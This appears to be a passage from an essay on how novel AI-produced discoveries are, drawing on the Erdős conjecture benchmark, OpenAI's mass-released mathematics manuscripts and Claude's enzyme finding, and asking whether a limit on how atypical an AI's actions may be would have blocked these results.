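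Mathematics is a better test than games because an unsolved problem has no solution in the past data, but people can easily be wrong about which problems are unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten open problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing papers. The results were useful but not novel. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know a solution.

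AI systems have since solved problems that really were open. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of these problems were obscure and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make an exception for three famous problems. One is the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI had disproved it.

To get a fairer sample, they listed 68 conjectures in advance, which Bloom considered the most interesting and apparently difficult of those still open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two,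 and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | What Astra established | What mathematicians had expected | How it did so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums can be denser than Erdős conjectured | The opposite | Linear algebra, which Bloom found more natural to restate in terms of lattices |
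| 74 | A network close enough to needing only two colours never needs more than three | Erdős and two colleagues suspected the opposite | An elementary argument that proceeds in stages |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from any set of n numbers have at least about √n different prime factors | A weaker version of this | Three short elementary proofs |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every branching pattern of a given size | This | A short count of the ways to order the network's points |
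| 571 | Every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occurs in a certain family of network problems | This | A difficult proof whose relation to earlier work is still unclear |

Problem 548 is a particularly good counterexample to the idea that new results must be unlike past ones. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1962 and succeeded only in special cases. Astra's proof, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "surprisingly short and elegant", counts a collection of orderings exactly, then bounds the same count by induction. Both techniques are standard in this part of mathematics, and the new idea was the choice of what to count. People had also expected the result to be true, so little about it differed from past mathematics except that nobody had proved it before.

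The answer to Problem 1 was unusual in one respect, because it contradicts Erdős's conjecture. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. A system that favoured conclusions experts already believed would have been pushed towards trying to prove the conjecture, which is impossible.

Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious about judging how new the ideas are. They write that even a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Lean makes it almost certain that the five proofs are correct, but mathematicians had not yet fully understood them.

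Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, using at least three different arguments. This suggests, with 95% confidence, that its chance of success per attempt was above about 60%. A disproof that no person had found since at least 1982 was therefore a typical output of Astra. Whether the disproof counts as likely depends on whether it is compared with the model's own output or with the human record.

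Repeated attempts failed on most of the list, though. Epoch AI's researchers completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the benchmark, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them through a single release by OpenAI that month.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or roughly 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 21% were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs.

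The blog post *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected first impressions from mathematicians who knew the problems, and they differed in how surprising they found the results. Tim Santens had considered one result, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu was not very surprised that a conjecture in his field had turned out false, but he wondered how the model had shown it.

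Roman Sauer thought two problems "could not be farther apart", but he recognized the same trick, along with two papers that used it, in the model's solutions to both. The trick replaces a smooth geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, and he has applied it himself several times in unexpected places. He called both solutions deeply creative. This looks a lot like the pattern that Uzzi and colleagues found, in which familiar material appears in an unusual combination.

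The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects more than recombination. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credits all 372 results with "clever new ideas" that would lead to practical uses once people understood them. But he wrote this within three days of the release, when nobody could have read 722 manuscripts carefully. Sauer reacted just as quickly, but he knew the construction he was describing well from his own work, so his comment is better evidence about the two solutions that use it.

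Poor writing has made it harder to judge how new the methods are. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. The argument in a manuscript like that could be well known or entirely new.

Not all the results are certain, either. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had confirmed that the statements proved in Lean matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos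 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about errors, possibly serious, in the majority that had no Lean proof.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

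The same article describes three further claims that OpenAI made on 26 October. One was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. Experts had long assumed the hypothesis was true. OpenAI released that disproof and a proof of a geometrical conjecture for specialists to examine. It withheld the third result, a 1,147-page proof of part of a problem in the mathematics of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists reviewed it. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether that proof is correct or whether its method is familiar.

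These results show that a strong system can produce many new results in mathematics, but the system was not working under a typicality limit. Lean accepts any valid proof and rejects any invalid one, however strange or ordinary it looks. Mathematicians can let an AI search widely because a wrong proof does little damage and a computer can often find the error. A developer who could check every plan for curing cancer as reliably would have much less need for a typicality limit.

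### An enzyme beside a repeated sequence

In biology, the unusual thing may be what the AI finds in nature rather than anything the AI does. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the search in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They had copies of Claude examine genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude noticed that one of these genes was beside a partner gene and a series of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long.

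About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours on the task, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. They picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising, work that might take an experienced scientist weeks or months. The researchers asked only for "interesting new examples", so Claude had to decide what was interesting.

Claude applied a familiar method at great speed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that scientists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene-editing medicines, as an odd repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. Yoon and colleagues add that many discoveries in sequence databases began when a researcher spotted something atypical. Searching for atypical sequences is therefore typical scientific behaviour, and a limit on how unusual Claude's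 actions could be would not necessarily have prevented this discovery.

The result may not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years without publishing their findings. They had also shared key results with Claude during that work. He worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

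NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reported in October that there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work. It added that Anthropic credits earlier research with identifying the enzyme and claims only to have recognized the repeats beside it. If Anthropic is right about the training, two groups found the same system independently. That would be good evidence that Claude had worked it out, but it would also mean that people could make the discovery with ordinary methods.

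The system's value is equally uncertain, because nobody has established what it does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary, and said they did not demonstrate gene editing. In October the work had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The observation is promising, but it is too early to count it among the valuable outcomes that premise 3 is about.

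### Results, methods and steps

The cases look different once the result, the method and the single steps are separated.

| Case | Result | Method | Single steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly cited papers | Not measured | Mostly conventional sources | A few unusual pairs of sources |
| AlphaGo's second game | An ordinary win | A common technique | One move at about 1 in 10,000 |
| Erdős problem 548 | What people expected | Counting and induction | Routine, apart from the choice of what to count |
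| Erdős problem 1 | Contrary to Erdős's conjecture | Linear algebra | Valid, but experts had not fully digested them |
| The two solutions Sauer recognized | Answers to open problems | A known construction in an unexpected place | Unknown |
| The enzyme system | An odd sequence of unknown use | Inspecting sequences for oddities | Routine |

None of these cases clearly required a method unlike any used before, although the manuscripts that nobody has understood, or Astra's proof for problem 571, might contain one. Where specialists could identify what was unusual, it was most often a conclusion or where someone applied a familiar tool. A limit on methods might therefore have done little harm in these cases, but a limit on results would have done more, because it could have excluded the answer to problem 1 for being unexpected.

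But the classification is easier to make afterwards. Anyone who has read the proof of problem 548 can see that its methods, counting and induction, are standard. A developer setting a threshold beforehand would have had to decide whether counting an unfamiliar quantity was a harmless variation or a warning sign, and counting many other unfamiliar quantities proves nothing useful.

### Which discoveries people remember

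People also tend to remember the strangest cases. Suppose 1,000 useful results include 950 ordinary ones and 50 strange ones, and newspapers report ten of the ordinary ones and 40 of the strange ones. Then 80% of the reported results are strange, compared with 5% of all the useful ones. Similarly, Move 37 is famous because it surprised people, while AlphaGo's many good conventional moves are little known. Celebrated discoveries therefore make premise 3 seem more convincing than the full record justifies.

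The study by Uzzi and colleagues largely avoids this problem because it includes ordinary papers and failures as well as successes. The Erdős benchmark avoids part of it because Bloom chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI could solve. OpenAI's release is subject to it because the company chose which results were significant enough to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that in such evidence "successes are announced and failures are not." Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model could not solve.

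AI systems probably first solve the problems closest to existing techniques, so early successes may make discovery look more typical than it will be later. Fifty-one of Bloom's 68 conjectures were still open at the end of October. Some may need only a familiar tool in an unexpected place and a larger budget. Others may need methods that nobody has used, and we can learn little from the solutions so far about how atypical those methods would be.
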